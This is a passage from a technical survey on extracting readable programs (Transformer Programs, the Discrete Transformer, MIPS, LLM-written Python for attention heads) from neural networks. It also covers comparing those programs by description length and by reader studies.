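| Second head's gates | 17.1%, 13.7%, 20.2% |
| All of these | 23.2%, 23.6%, 24.1% |

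The language contains a short solution to this task, but the attention choices are hard to find by training. Friedman and colleagues say that a single random part in either attention layer prevents success. The first head's predicate table is a partial exception, since one run without it reached 99.1%.

Moving from mixtures to single choices reduces accuracy further. In one of Lee and colleagues' addition runs, the network got 90.50% of complete answers right after 71 passes, while still using mixtures, but the program extracted at that point got only 14.16% right. By the end of training, the network had settled on single choices and its accuracy had fallen to 56.12%. On double histogram, five runs all exceeded 99.89% accuracy with mixtures, but the accuracy of their final programs ranged from 32.01% to 100%.

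The poor results on ordering by frequency may be due partly to the language, not just to optimisation. Lee and colleagues wrote a correct program for that task, but it needs a lookup table that takes the count and first position of every symbol as input. The table's size grows roughly as N^V for inputs of length N with V symbols, which is about 262,000 entries for N = 8 and V = 6. Each lookup table in Friedman and colleagues' networks reads only two variables, so the hand-written program does not show that such a network could represent a solution.

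### Adaptive Transformer Programs

*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) changed both the training and the language. During training, the method gradually replaces the softmax in the Gumbel relaxation with sparsemax, which can give an option a weight of exactly zero. If two options' scores differ by 1, softmax still gives the lower-scoring one a weight of 27%, while sparsemax gives it 0%.

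Lai-Dang and colleagues also let each categorical head blend its predicate table with a more flexible scoring rule. A small network sets the balance according to how uncertain the table's choice is. Numerical heads can use positions as well as counts. These additions make the language more expressive, but the blend is hard to reconcile with a plain table. They describe the conversion to Python as essentially unchanged, but the sample code they compare contains only predicate tables, so it is unclear how that code represents the flexible rule.

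The adaptive method produced programs 5% to 33% shorter than the original method's on eight small tasks. Accuracy rose from 76.44% to 80.80% on ordering by frequency and from 66.78% to 91.81% on double histogram. The double histogram gain depends on a weak baseline, because Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.40% for the original method on that task. When Lee and colleagues built their own version of the adaptive method, it averaged 64.98% on ordering by frequency, compared with 81.78% for the original method in the same setting. Implementation details may explain this result, but the improvement is not yet well established.

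### The Discrete Transformer

Predicate and lookup tables suit variables with a few possible values, but not speeds or heights. The Discrete Transformer from *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) makes every variable a single number. Each attention head copies one number from one position. Small, separate MLPs do the arithmetic, each reading two variables and returning one number. Training again lowers a temperature to turn mixtures into choices, with the same change from softmax to sparsemax.

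The program does not follow mechanically from the weights, as it does for a Transformer Program. Zhang and colleagues recover it in three stages:

1. They test whether each head's attention fits one of two patterns: a fixed number of positions back, or the largest or smallest value in a recent window.
2. They record the inputs and outputs of each small MLP and run symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits such a table.
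3. They start from the variables with large weights in the final output and replace each one with its pattern or formula until only the inputs remain.

One task was to output the parity of the last two bits. With x for the current bit and p for the previous one, the recovered program was

v = 3.57·(p − 0.41)·(x − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56·v + 0.17·x + 0.17·p

Multiplying this out gives x + p − 2xp, apart from rounding. The formula equals 0 when the bits are the same and 1 when they differ, so it is a correct program for parity of two bits, although this is hard to see in the first version.

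Limiting each MLP to two inputs keeps the formula search small, but it also affects what training can find. On the parity of the last three bits, a small model with two-input MLPs had an error of 0.469, about as bad as always answering one half. With three inputs, the error fell almost to zero. The two-input model had two layers, and two two-input steps in sequence can compute this parity, so this failure also seems to come from training. Allowing four inputs made the results worse on two other tasks.

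Zhang and colleagues compared the Discrete Transformer with MIPS, which turns recurrent networks into Python, on 24 tasks from the MIPS benchmark. MIPS produced perfect programs for 21 tasks and the Discrete Transformer for 20. The selection somewhat favours the Discrete Transformer, because they left out tasks, such as recognising palindromes, whose rules its formula search could not express with its usual operators.

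The tasks also differ in difficulty from those in earlier sections. The Discrete Transformer scored 100% on running parity, but it received its earlier outputs as inputs, so it only had to combine the last answer with the next bit, much like the decision list that could test its own previous answer. Some programs also work only for inputs of length ten, the length used throughout. The program for a running sum adds the latest total to the number nine positions back, which is where the next input lies when ten inputs come before the outputs. A different input length would need a different offset. On balanced brackets, the program was right 98% of the time, and MIPS did not find a perfect program either.

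The tasks did not include majority, and a pointer that copies a single value is poorly suited to counting. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that tasks combining information from many positions may need more layers as inputs get longer. However, they also added an averaging operation to the language and used it to recover a program for the mean of all the numbers so far. For bits, computing majority then only requires checking whether that mean exceeds one half.

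The clearest advantage over MIPS is on tasks with continuous values, because MIPS has to convert hidden states into integers. Zhang and colleagues added five of these tasks, including a moving average, the height of a falling object and a damped oscillation. The typical error of the extracted programs ranged from 4 × 10⁻⁷ for the moving average to 0.009 for the falling object. Each error is in the units of its task, so the programs' relative accuracy can't be compared from these figures alone.

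### Different limits, different programs

Zhang and colleagues also changed what the network could do and looked at how the program changed. For the larger of the last two numbers, the usual program is

max(x, p) = p + ReLU(x − p)

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. When they removed the MLPs, the network could no longer calculate this. It learned an attention pattern that selects the larger number and copies it.

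In the second experiment, the network simulated a spring. The usual program computes each output y from the two previous outputs and the current input x:

y_t = y_{t−1} − y_{t−2} + x_t

Zhang and colleagues then hid the last two outputs from the network. It found a rule that looks further back:

y_t = −y_{t−3} + x_t + x_{t−1}

The two rules are equivalent when their starting values match, so no test on outputs can tell them apart. By the first rule, y_{t−1} equals y_{t−2} − y_{t−3} + x_{t−1}. Substituting this into the first rule cancels y_{t−2} and gives the second rule.

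This control is useful to someone who wants a program of a particular form, but it also means that the program partly reflects the limits the designer chose. An ordinary network trained on the same data may solve the task differently from the restricted network.

### New networks and networks already in use

One objection to all these methods is that they explain only networks built to be explained. A hospital or company that already relies on an ordinary transformer learns nothing about it by training a Transformer Program on the same data. Friedman and colleagues accept this, since their goal was to design a more interpretable transformer, not to extract rules from an existing one.

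The papers implicitly reply that people could use the interpretable network in place of the ordinary one. A Transformer Program then has complete behavioural fidelity, and its variables are the network's own, so mechanistic faithfulness is not a separate question. This is not fully true of the Discrete Transformer, because its formulas are fitted to the MLPs and may be slightly wrong.

A Transformer Program can replace a standard transformer only where the restricted network performs well enough. On labelling names of people, places and organisations in news articles, it scored 76.1 against the standard transformer's 70.5 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed names and false alarms. It was also competitive on three of four text-classification tasks. But these were small models trained on short texts, and the large accuracy gap on longer algorithmic inputs suggests that replacement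 would lose much accuracy on harder tasks. None of this work offers a replacement for a large language model.

An analyst could instead train a restricted network to imitate the outputs of the network already in use, as VIPER does with decision trees. But if the original network simulated the spring with its last two outputs, the imitation might use the output from three steps back and still produce the same outputs every time. The analyst could intervene on the original network to find out which rule it uses.

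## Extracting a short Python program

Python can express all three example functions, so the harder problem is finding the right program among so many. One approach is to allow only a small, fixed part of the language. MIPS, the system by Michaud and colleagues that turns recurrent networks into code, fills the gaps in a ready-made loop with short formulas. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) instead lets a language model write any Python function and then measures how well the function fits.

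### A loop with gaps for formulas

Every MIPS program has the same structure as the recurrent network it comes from. In slightly simplified notation, the template is:

```
def f(s):
    a = ...; b = ...           # starting values
    ys = []
    for x in s:
        a, b = ..., ...        # update: formulas in a, b and x
        ys.append(...)         # output: a formula in a and b
    return ys
```

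The number of variables can vary, but a program cannot contain a second loop or define its own functions. For running parity, MIPS found a program that writes the two-state parity machine as a formula. Its one variable, `a`, starts at 0. At each step, the program replaces `a` with `a ^ x`, which is 1 if the two bits differ, and outputs `a`.

MIPS trains a separate network for each task and looks for the smallest one that works. A network's size is defined by the length of its hidden state and the width and depth of each of the two MLPs that compute the update and the output. MIPS tries larger and larger networks, with five random starts each, until one gets all 65,536 examples in a test batch right, then searches backwards for a smaller one. Sixteen of the 62 benchmark tasks needed a hidden state of length only 1. To output the number from k steps earlier, the smallest network had a hidden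 state of length k + 1, just enough to store the current input and the k before it.

Even a small network can have untidy weights. Suppose a network stores a running total. If we double the stored number everywhere and halve the weight that turns it into an output, every answer stays the same. With several hidden numbers, any reversible linear mixture of them works equally well, and training settles on an arbitrary one. MIPS removes much of this arbitrariness in five steps:

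1. Whitening rescales and mixes the hidden numbers so that they vary equally and without correlation, which makes the next step more stable.
2. A change to Jordan normal form, a standard way of simplifying a matrix, reduces how much the hidden numbers influence one another.
3. A Toeplitz transformation uses the freedom that remains to simplify how the input enters the update.
4. De-biasing moves constants that never affect the next step into the output formula.
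5. Quantisation rounds every weight that is within 0.01 of a whole number.

The sum of the last five numbers shows how much this can help. Without these steps, MIPS extracted the following update and output:

```
a, b, c, d, e = -b+c+190, b-c-d-e+x+480, b-e+8, -b+e-x+472, a+b-e-187
output = 483 - d
```

With them, it extracted:

```
a, b, c, d, e = x, a, b, c, d
output = a + b + c + d + e
```

With the right starting values, the two programs give the same output on every input, but only the second makes it obvious that the program adds up five stored numbers. An automaton for this task needs 10,000 states even when the inputs are single digits.

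### Reading integers from hidden states

A hidden state consists of continuous numbers, while the program's variables are integers or bits. Suppose a network has one hidden number and it only ever takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbouring values are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5, all multiples of 1.5. We can therefore write each value as

h = 1.5·k + 0.2, with k = 1, 2, 4, 5

The program can store k instead of h. The value for k = 3 would be 4.7, which did not occur in the data. Regularly spaced points like these form a lattice.

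MIPS finds the spacing with Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, which divides one gap by another and continues with the remainder until nothing is left. Here 3.0 = 2 × 1.5 + 0, so the answer is 1.5. Noise makes this harder. If the first three values were 1.71, 3.19 and 6.22, the gaps would be 1.48 and 3.03, and the first division would give

3.03 = 2 × 1.48 + 0.07

If the algorithm treats 0.07 as zero, it returns a spacing of 1.48, which is about right. If it doesn't, the next division is 1.48 = 21 × 0.07 + 0.01, and the algorithm eventually returns a spacing of 0.01. The hidden states then become integers in the hundreds with no visible pattern.

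To choose the tolerance, MIPS tries many values and keeps the lattice with the shortest description length, which counts both the size of the integers and the remaining errors. A very fine lattice has small errors but large integers. For networks with several hidden numbers, the method works with areas or volumes instead of gaps.

The numbering of a lattice is partly arbitrary. We could equally number the four values 0, 1, 3 and 4, or count downwards. This explains some strange constants in the extracted programs. For a running sum, MIPS produced a program that starts a variable at 884, subtracts each input from it, and outputs 884 minus the variable. The program is correct, but a reader has to work out that 884 is arbitrary.

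### Reading bits from hidden states

In other networks the hidden states form tight clusters that stand for combinations of bits. Two bits produce four clusters, but nothing marks which cluster is 00, 01, 10 or 11. MIPS tries every assignment and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.

| Bits | Clusters | Possible assignments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 40,320 |
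| 4 | 16 | About 2.09 × 10¹³ |

At a million assignments per second, a four-bit search would take about eight months. Many assignments differ only in the order of the bits or in which value of a bit counts as 0. Trying just one assignment from each such group would reduce the search to about 54 billion assignments, or 15 hours, but might miss a slightly shorter formula. A five-bit search would still take far too long.

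MIPS reaches the same limit on the benchmark's parity tasks. It found programs for the parity of the last two bits and the last three, which use two and three variables. It failed on the parity of the last four bits, where the state must hold the three latest bits and the current output, which have 16 possible combinations. The number of combinations is a likely cause of the failure, though Michaud and colleagues do not name it as one.

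### The binary adder

One task was to add two binary numbers, given as lists of bits with the lowest bit first. The hidden states formed four clusters, and MIPS turned them into two variables that both start at 0:

```
for c, d in zip(s, t):
    a, b = b ^ c ^ d, b + c + d > 1
    ys.append(a)
```

Here `c` and `d` are the current bits of the two numbers, `a` is the output, and `b` is the carry. The table shows the program adding 7 and 3.

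| Step | Bit of 7 | Bit of 3 | Carry before | Output | Carry after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output, read from the highest bit down, is 1010, which is 10 in decimal. This is the ripple-carry method, which is how people add on paper. Written as an automaton, the same machine has four states and 16 transitions, and a reader would have to work out from the transition table that one part of the state is a carry.

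Michaud and colleagues translated the adder into Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs, and proved that it adds any two ten-bit numbers correctly, writing the necessary annotations by hand. The proof covers only the program, but an analyst could also check the network by running it on every pair of ten-bit numbers, since there are only 1,048,576.

### The permitted operators

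Once the hidden states are integers or bits, the update and the output are lookup tables, and MIPS looks for a short formula for each. If a table's inputs and output are all bits, MIPS can always list the input combinations that give 1 and join them with "or". When the order of the inputs does not matter, it also tries a formula based on the number of 1s, such as `b + c + d > 1` in the adder. It keeps the shortest formula that works.

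For integers, MIPS first tries a linear formula with whole-number coefficients. If that fails, it runs a general search with ten operators.

| Symbol | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `>` | 1 | The argument plus 1 |
| `<` | 1 | The argument minus 1 |
| `~` | 1 | The argument with its sign changed |
| `A` | 1 | The absolute value |
| `D` | 1 | 1 if the argument is 0, otherwise 0 |
| `H` | 1 | Listed in the paper without a definition |
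| `+`, `-`, `*` | 2 | Sum, difference, product |
| `%` | 2 | Remainder after division |

The search covers formulas of up to six symbols. There are about 65,000 of these with two variables and no constants, so a computer can try them all quickly. MIPS accepts a formula if it is right on 100 data points. If no formula passes, MIPS inserts the variable `a`, which produces a program that runs but gives wrong answers. So an analyst has to test every extracted program, even those that run without errors.

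A correct program can also be longer than necessary. For the AND of two bits, `c and d` would be enough, but MIPS returned a program with two variables, one of which has an update formula with six cases. Some of these cases depend on earlier values of the variables, although those values never affect the output.

### What MIPS solved

MIPS produced a perfect program for 32 of the 62 tasks. Each task is to turn one or two lists of 10 or 20 numbers into a new list. In the published version of the paper, Michaud and colleagues also state which type of formula search each task needs. Breaking the result down by type is more informative than giving only the total.

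| Type of search | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formulas | 18 | 17 |
| Formulas for bits | 15 | 10 |
| General search with the ten operators | 27 | 5 |
| None expected to work | 2 | 0 |

Fourteen of the 17 linear successes are tasks such as adding up the last few numbers or repeating an earlier one, so the overall success rate of about one half depends heavily on how many such tasks the benchmark contains. Michaud and colleagues left out tasks that their networks could not learn perfectly, so the failures come from extraction, not training.

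GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model in January 2024, attempted the same tasks. For each task, it received two example lists of ten numbers, had to propose a formula and then write Python, and got three attempts. It solved 30 tasks, including 11 that MIPS did not. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest because it used a model from early 2024. It also did not test extraction, since GPT-4 Turbo saw the examples but not the network.

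### Failures of the language and failures of the fit

Of the three example functions, MIPS succeeded on parity but failed on majority and balanced brackets. Michaud and colleagues say it failed on majority because recurrent networks can store information in continuous values, while MIPS has variables only for bits and integers.

This doesn't mean that the language lacks a program for majority. We can store the lead of 1s over 0s as an integer and update it with a linear formula:

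```
a = a + 2*x - 1
output = D(D(A(a) + a))
```

If the lead is 3, `A(a) + a` is 6, the inner `D` gives 0 and the outer `D` gives 1. If the lead is zero or negative, `A(a) + a` is 0 and the output is 0. The output formula uses six symbols, which is within the limit. MIPS could not find this program because MIPS reads its variables from the hidden states, and the network did not store the lead as an integer.

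The network's size may have contributed. The smallest network for this task had a single hidden number, and its output was a linear function of that number. The hidden number had to stay close to one of two values, one for each answer, so it could probably store the lead only in small deviations from them. A slightly larger network could have stored the lead and the answer separately, so the smallest network for a task isn't always the easiest to translate.

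Michaud and colleagues suggest adding floating-point variables, and Zhang and colleagues later used their Discrete Transformer to extract formulas for continuous values. For the majority task, a program with a continuous variable might reproduce the network accurately, but it would be less familiar to readers than one with a counter.

Noise caused other failures, including one on the task of subtracting the absolute value of the previous number from that of the current one. The right formula takes only five symbols, but the lookup table from the network contained a few wrong integers, and the search accepts only formulas that fit exactly. Michaud and colleagues say a person could still recognise the pattern in the table. They expect a smaller range of training values would help.

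Addition with remainders is a similar case. MIPS found `(b+a)%3` for remainders after division by three but failed for every divisor from four to eight. The formula for four has the same form, so the operators probably did not cause the failures. The networks did grow, from one hidden number for division by three to 67 for division by eight.

The six-symbol limit may be one reason MIPS also failed to extract the running minimum and maximum. The usual formula for the smaller of two numbers, half of a + x − |a − x|, takes nine symbols even if halving counts as a single operator.

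### Open Python for attention heads

MIPS describes a whole network, but only a very small one. Hayes and colleagues work with much larger language models and describe one kind of component, the attention head. For each head, they want a Python function that takes a sentence and predicts how strongly each token attends to each earlier token. The method has four steps:

1. Run the language model on simple children's stories and record the head's attention weights.
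2. Summarise the strongest 2.5% of the weights in a prompt, and ask another language model to write a Python function that reproduces the pattern.
3. Score the function, show the second model where it did best and worst, and ask for one revision. Keep the better version.
4. Compare every head with the functions written for other heads too, and choose the one that fits best.

The prompt in their appendix concerns a head in the first layer of GPT-2 small. On a sentence about a smiling girl, nearly every token attends to itself with a weight above 0.96. A function this simple would fit those examples well:

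```
def predict_attention_map(sentence):
    tokens = gpt2_tokenize(sentence)
    return tokens, np.eye(len(tokens))
```

The last line returns a table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so each token attends only to itself.

The researchers kept one program for each of the 1,664 attention heads in BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. Producing the programs with Claude Sonnet 4 took fewer than 4,000 candidates and cost about $150, or nine cents per program kept. In MIPS, the number of bits and symbols limits what the search can cover, whereas here the cost depends mainly on the number of proposals.

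Hayes and colleagues measure fit by the overlap between the real attention weights A and the predicted weights P:

overlap = Σ min(A, P) / Σ max(A, P)

Suppose a token gives 80% of its attention to the first token and 20% to the previous one, while the program predicts 100% for the first. The smaller values sum to 0.8 and the larger ones to 1.2, so the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67%. In general, if the program puts a share d of the attention in the wrong place, the overlap is (1 − d)/(1 + d). An overlap of 69% corresponds to about 18% misplaced attention, and 79% to about 12%.

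| Model | Heads | Mean overlap of the best program | Best program, appendix figures | Program written for that head | Heads that another head's program fitted better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 69% | 61% | 46% | 95.8% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 74% | 67% | 28% | 99.9% |
| Llama-3B | 672 | 79% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The paper does not explain why its two sets of averages differ. In both sets, the programs did much better than random or uniform attention. They did worst on BERT, in which tokens can attend in both directions.

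Many heads in language models put most of their attention on the first token, which makes these averages less impressive. This pattern, called an attention sink, seems to give a head somewhere to attend when it has little to contribute. A program that always selects the first token will score well on such heads. Hayes and colleagues found that first-token programs dominate the early layers of GPT-2, and acknowledge that many high-scoring programs are not very complex.

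### Replacing heads with programs

To test whether the programs capture what the heads do, Hayes and colleagues inserted the predicted attention weights into the running model, replacing heads in order from most to least overlap. Each program determines only where its head attends. The network's own weights still determine what information the head takes from those positions, so even a perfect program would explain only part of the head.

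They first measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the words that actually come next. They report that replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. That number means little by itself, since a model may not need all its heads. They ran two comparisons, taking the heads in the same order. One deleted each head's contribution, and the other used a program from the wrong category, such as a grammatical pattern for a head that attends to the first token.

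Replacing the first 5% to 10% of heads with programs from the wrong category raised perplexity by more than 1,000%. Deleting heads raised it less, but still more than replacing them with matching programs at every level tested for GPT-2 and Llama-3B. For TinyLlama, deletion and replacement with matching programs had indistinguishable effects until about a quarter of the heads had been removed or replaced. Hayes and colleagues think the first heads in the order are mostly attention sinks, which the model can do without.

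The deletion baseline matters even more for the question-answering tests. Replacing 30% to 40% of the heads caused no significant loss of accuracy across six benchmarks, and the researchers conclude that their method captures nearly the full role of up to that many heads. But deleting the same heads gave almost the same results until about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were gone. Over that range, accuracy on the benchmarks is not evidence that the programs describe the heads well. Each benchmark also used only 200 questions, so a difference of a few percentage points could be due to chance. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are better evidence that the programs capture something the models use.

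### What limits the search when the grammar does not

A suitable program for a head almost certainly exists in open Python, so the proposals seem to be the bottleneck. For TinyLlama, the program written from a head's own data had an average overlap of 28%, while the best program in the collection, which included programs written for other heads, reached 67%. Python could therefore express a better program, but the proposing model had not written it when shown that head.

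If a program written for one head fits hundreds of others better than their own programs do, it probably describes a broad pattern that they share and may leave out the details that make each head different. Hayes and colleagues report that a few types of program dominate in Llama-3B and that these seem to identify the right family for most heads but not the specific variant.

The prompt also affects which programs the model proposes. It instructs the model to look for positional patterns, such as attending to the previous or first token, syntactic patterns, such as attending to the head of a phrase, and mixtures of the two. It shows mainly the strongest attention weights, which makes broad, even attention harder to notice. Sometimes a program includes a feature that the attention head doesn't have. For example, one program for a BERT head predicted that tokens attend to themselves when they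 did not.

The proposing model could use NumPy for calculations and spaCy and NLTK for language processing, and these libraries act as primitives. With spaCy, finding the subject of a verb takes a line or two, so patterns based on grammar become short programs. A pattern that depends on whether a character in the story is lying would need much more code, and the model is unlikely to propose it. Even the short program may explain less than it seems to, because spaCy's parser is a trained model, and calling it does not show how the head finds the subject without a parser to call.

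An analyst can loosen these limits without changing the language. Hayes and colleagues suggest replacing the single round of revision with several rounds and stronger feedback. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) makes the proposing model an agent with access to the transformer and a set of helper files. The agent plans an observation, writes code to carry it out, and revises the code if it fails. It can then collect data that a fixed prompt would leave out, although the helper files still make some observations easier than others.

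### Programs read directly from weights

Some experiments from late 2026 give a language model no examples, only the network's weights printed as text. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) compares this to reading a program instead of watching it run, because the model cannot run the network.

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), two language models independently translated a network that plays the video game Breakout into Python. Both programs chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. But another language model, GPT-6 Astra, had written the network's weights directly instead of training it, and the paper concludes that such networks behave like compiled programs. Translating one back into Python is therefore much easier than extracting a program from an ordinary trained network.

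Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, tested how far such answers depend on the model's priors. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small language models, trained on Python code, Japanese in Latin letters, and English. Claude's answer included "English" in all 15 runs. For networks that generate images of circles, squares and triangles, it named handwritten digits, a very common training set, in 11 of 21 runs. But its answers also included the correct copying head in all 15 language-model runs. Kundu concludes that Claude can read structures it recognises or can construct, but falls back on familiar answers when asked about training data.

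Claude showed the same preference in Kundu's experiments, where every control network it wrote or repaired implemented a known textbook controller. This strengthens the concern that a model proposing programs may return the textbook algorithm even when the network uses a different one.

Kundu's controls suggest a way to check for this. He included ten untrained networks, and Claude correctly identified them all. An analyst could likewise ask the proposing model for programs from a network trained on the task, an untrained one, and one with a deliberate fault, without revealing which is which. If the model returns the same textbook program for all three, the program comes from the model's own training and not from the network.

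## Comparing size and readability across languages

The sizes of an automaton, a decision list and a Python program extracted from the same network are measured in different units (states, rules and lines). A state in a two-symbol automaton has two arrows and an output, while a decision-list rule for ten-bit parity has ten tests and an answer, so comparing the number of states with the number of rules is a poor way to judge which program is simpler.

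Even line counts are not comparable across languages. In D-RASP, one `select` line with the primitive `k==q-1` makes each position attend to the one before it. Friedman and colleagues' Python version of their letter-and-digit program uses a 17-line function for nearly the same operation because it lists the positions case by case. For example, one case matches a query at position 5 to a key at position 4. The translation method also affects program length. Huang and colleagues note that earlier translations of transformers into logic usually write one formula for each number in the residual stream, so a wider network gives a longer program even if it computes the same function.

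### One scale for programs and errors

Description length measures every program in bits. Choosing one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits, so a choice between two options takes one bit and a choice among eight takes three. A two-part description length adds the cost of the program to the cost of its errors:

total = bits for the program + bits for the errors

We could send a colleague the network's outputs on a set of test inputs they already have by sending a program, followed by a list of the inputs on which it disagrees with the network. The whole message is short when the program is short and disagrees with the network on few inputs.

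To use this measure, we need a code for each language. An automaton with s states over two symbols has 2s arrows. Naming the state at the end of an arrow takes log₂ s bits, and each state needs one more bit for its output:

bits for an automaton = 2s·log₂(s) + s

The start state always comes first, and the sizes below exclude the few bits that give the number of states. The parity machine takes 4·1 + 2 = 6 bits, and the six-state bracket machine takes about 37. Each size is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible tables (64 and 139 billion), so each extra bit doubles that number.

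In a decision list with full-length rules, each rule takes one bit per position and one for the answer. Ten-bit parity needs 512 rules of 11 bits and a one-bit default, or 5,633 bits. Listing the answers to all 1,024 strings in order, without any rules, would take 1,024 bits, less than a fifth as many.

The earlier search example used a language of formulas over counts, with two variables and ten operators, so each symbol takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits. If the operator always comes before its arguments, the formula needs no end marker. Parity, `remainder(ones)`, then takes about 7 bits, and majority, `ones > zeros`, takes about 11.

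| Function | Program | Bits for length 10 | Bits for length 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Automaton | 6 | 6 |
| Parity | Full-length decision list | 5,633 | About 6 × 10³¹ |
| Parity | Formula over counts | 7 | 7 |
| Majority | Automaton | 205 | 3,277 |
| Majority | Formula over counts | 11 | 11 |
| Brackets at most four deep | Automaton | 37 | 37 |
| Brackets at most four deep | Full-length decision list | 452 | About 10²⁵ |

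These numbers depend on the encoding. If it also lets rules skip positions, each position has three options (0, 1 or either) and takes 1.58 bits, so the same parity list takes 8,628 bits.

### The price of an error

Suppose a program gives the wrong yes-or-no answer on ten of 1,000 test strings. To correct its answers, we only have to identify those ten strings. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten strings from 1,000, so identifying them takes about 78 bits. With more than two possible outputs, we also have to give the right answer for each error.

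For example, suppose a network correctly recognises balanced brackets nested at most four deep, and an extraction returns five automata, each with a different maximum depth. The test set contains all 1,024 strings of ten brackets, and the network accepts 41 of them.

| Deepest brackets accepted | States | Program bits | Errors | Fidelity | Error bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; rejects everything | 1 | 1.0 | 41 | 96.0% | 244.3 | 245.3 |
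| 1 | 3 | 12.5 | 40 | 96.1% | 239.7 | 252.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 20.0 | 25 | 97.6% | 165.9 | 185.9 |
| 3 | 5 | 28.2 | 7 | 99.3% | 57.7 | 85.9 |
| 4 | 6 | 37.0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 37.0 |

These machines have similar fidelity because most strings of brackets are invalid. Huang and colleagues keep the shortest program with at least 90% fidelity, which here would be the one-state machine. Their bracket task avoids this problem because it uses only valid strings. The six-state machine is clearly better by total description length. By the same measure, the extra states needed to accept depth 1 are not worthwhile, since they add 11.5 bits and save only 4.6 bits of corrections.

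The total of program bits and error bits depends on the size of the test set. At a 1% error rate, encoding the errors takes 78 bits for 1,000 strings but about 800 for 10,000, so a larger test set justifies a larger program. An analyst who can query the network can make the test set as large as they like, so they should fix its size before comparing programs, or report the program bits and the errors separately.

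### The cost of the language

A formula for parity takes 7 bits only because the colleague already knows what `remainder` and `ones` mean. The full message would also have to describe the language:

total = bits for the language + bits for the program + bits for the errors

This extra term cancels when we compare two programs in the same language, but not when we compare an automaton with a Python program. If we extract programs in one language from 100 networks, we count the term only once.

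The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language can affect the length of the shortest program for a task. Take two languages, A and B, that can each express every computation. Any program in B becomes a program in A if we put an interpreter for B, written in A, in front of it. The shortest program for a task in A is therefore longer than the shortest in B by at most the length of that interpreter, and the same holds in reverse. The interpreter's length is the same for every task, so the choice of language makes little relative difference to the length of very long programs.

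The programs here are far too short for that. The following Python code runs any two-symbol automaton, given its table of arrows `T` and its list of outputs `out`:

```
s = 0
for x in bits:
    s = T[s][x]
    print(out[s])
```

It has 54 characters, or 432 bits at eight bits per character. The parity machine's own table takes 6. A Python program that computes running parity directly takes 44 characters, or 352 bits:

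```
a = 0
for x in bits:
    a ^= x
    print(a)
```

The gap between 6 and 352 bits comes mostly from the assumptions built into each encoding, so it isn't evidence that automata describe parity more simply than Python does. The theorem also requires both languages to be able to express every computation, and automata and decision lists can't.

Some comparisons between languages hold despite this objection, such as those where the gap in size is too large for any reasonable interpreter to explain. The Python program for the sum of the last five digits has 94 characters, or 752 bits. The automaton for the same task has 10,000 states and 100,000 arrows. Each arrow must specify a next state and a sum from 0 to 45, which takes about 1.9 million bits in total. An interpreter for the few Python operations in the program would be much shorter than that.

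We can also compare how program size grows with input length. The number of bits needed to describe a language is the same at every input length, so it doesn't affect the growth. For majority, the automaton grows from 205 bits to 3,277 as the length limit rises from 10 to 100, while the formula stays at 11 bits. I would trust this comparison more than any single pair of totals.

### Content that a short program can hide

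A three-line D-RASP program can contain a matrix or an arbitrary function, and a line count ignores the complexity of both. Huang and colleagues extracted a short program that sorts numbers. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, it outputs 4, 9, 10, 15 and an end marker. A matrix in its first line gives the highest scores to numbers just above the current one, so each position mostly collects the next larger number. A later function turns this mixture into a single choice. When no larger number exists, attention spreads out and the function favours the end marker.

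The program simply keeps outputting the next larger number, but a reader can't tell that from its lines alone, which show only a selection, an average and a function. The reader must also examine the matrix and the function's behaviour on sample inputs, neither of which matched a primitive. With 50 symbols, such a matrix would have 2,500 entries, or 20,000 bits at eight bits each. Choosing a primitive from a library of 16 would take four bits, so replacing the matrix with a primitive would make the program much shorter without changing its line count.

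Another of their programs, whose task is to recognise a block of a's followed by blocks of b's, c's, d's and e's, has nearly all its content in one matrix. It uses no attention. One `project` line looks up which symbols may follow the current one, so the matrix is in effect an automaton's transition table.

An unexplained function is a more serious omission, because a reader cannot follow how it works. For the extracted bracket program, the description length should include the weights of the MLP in its second line, or the analyst should list that line separately as unexplained. Otherwise, an analyst could shrink any network to one line by calling the whole network a function.

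A Python program can hide content in its libraries. If a program for an attention head calls a ten-megabyte grammar parser, the call brings in 80 million bits. Friedman and colleagues' programs also depend on library functions, `select_closest` and `aggregate`, but these perform simple operations that a reader can learn once and then recognise. Their 300-line sorting program writes out its tables in full, but the tables are so long that the method is hard to see.

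### Experiments with readers

A program with fewer bits is not necessarily easier to read, so researchers have to test which programs people understand by giving them tasks and measuring how well they do.

*An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models* (Huysmans et al., 2011) compared four ways of presenting a classifier: decision tables, binary trees, ordinary if-then rules, and oblique rules, which test weighted combinations of variables. The researchers measured users' accuracy, response time and confidence when solving problems with each format. Decision tables did significantly better on all three measures, and users voted them the easiest to use. This gives some reason to present a small automaton as a table instead of a diagram, although the experiment did not include automata.

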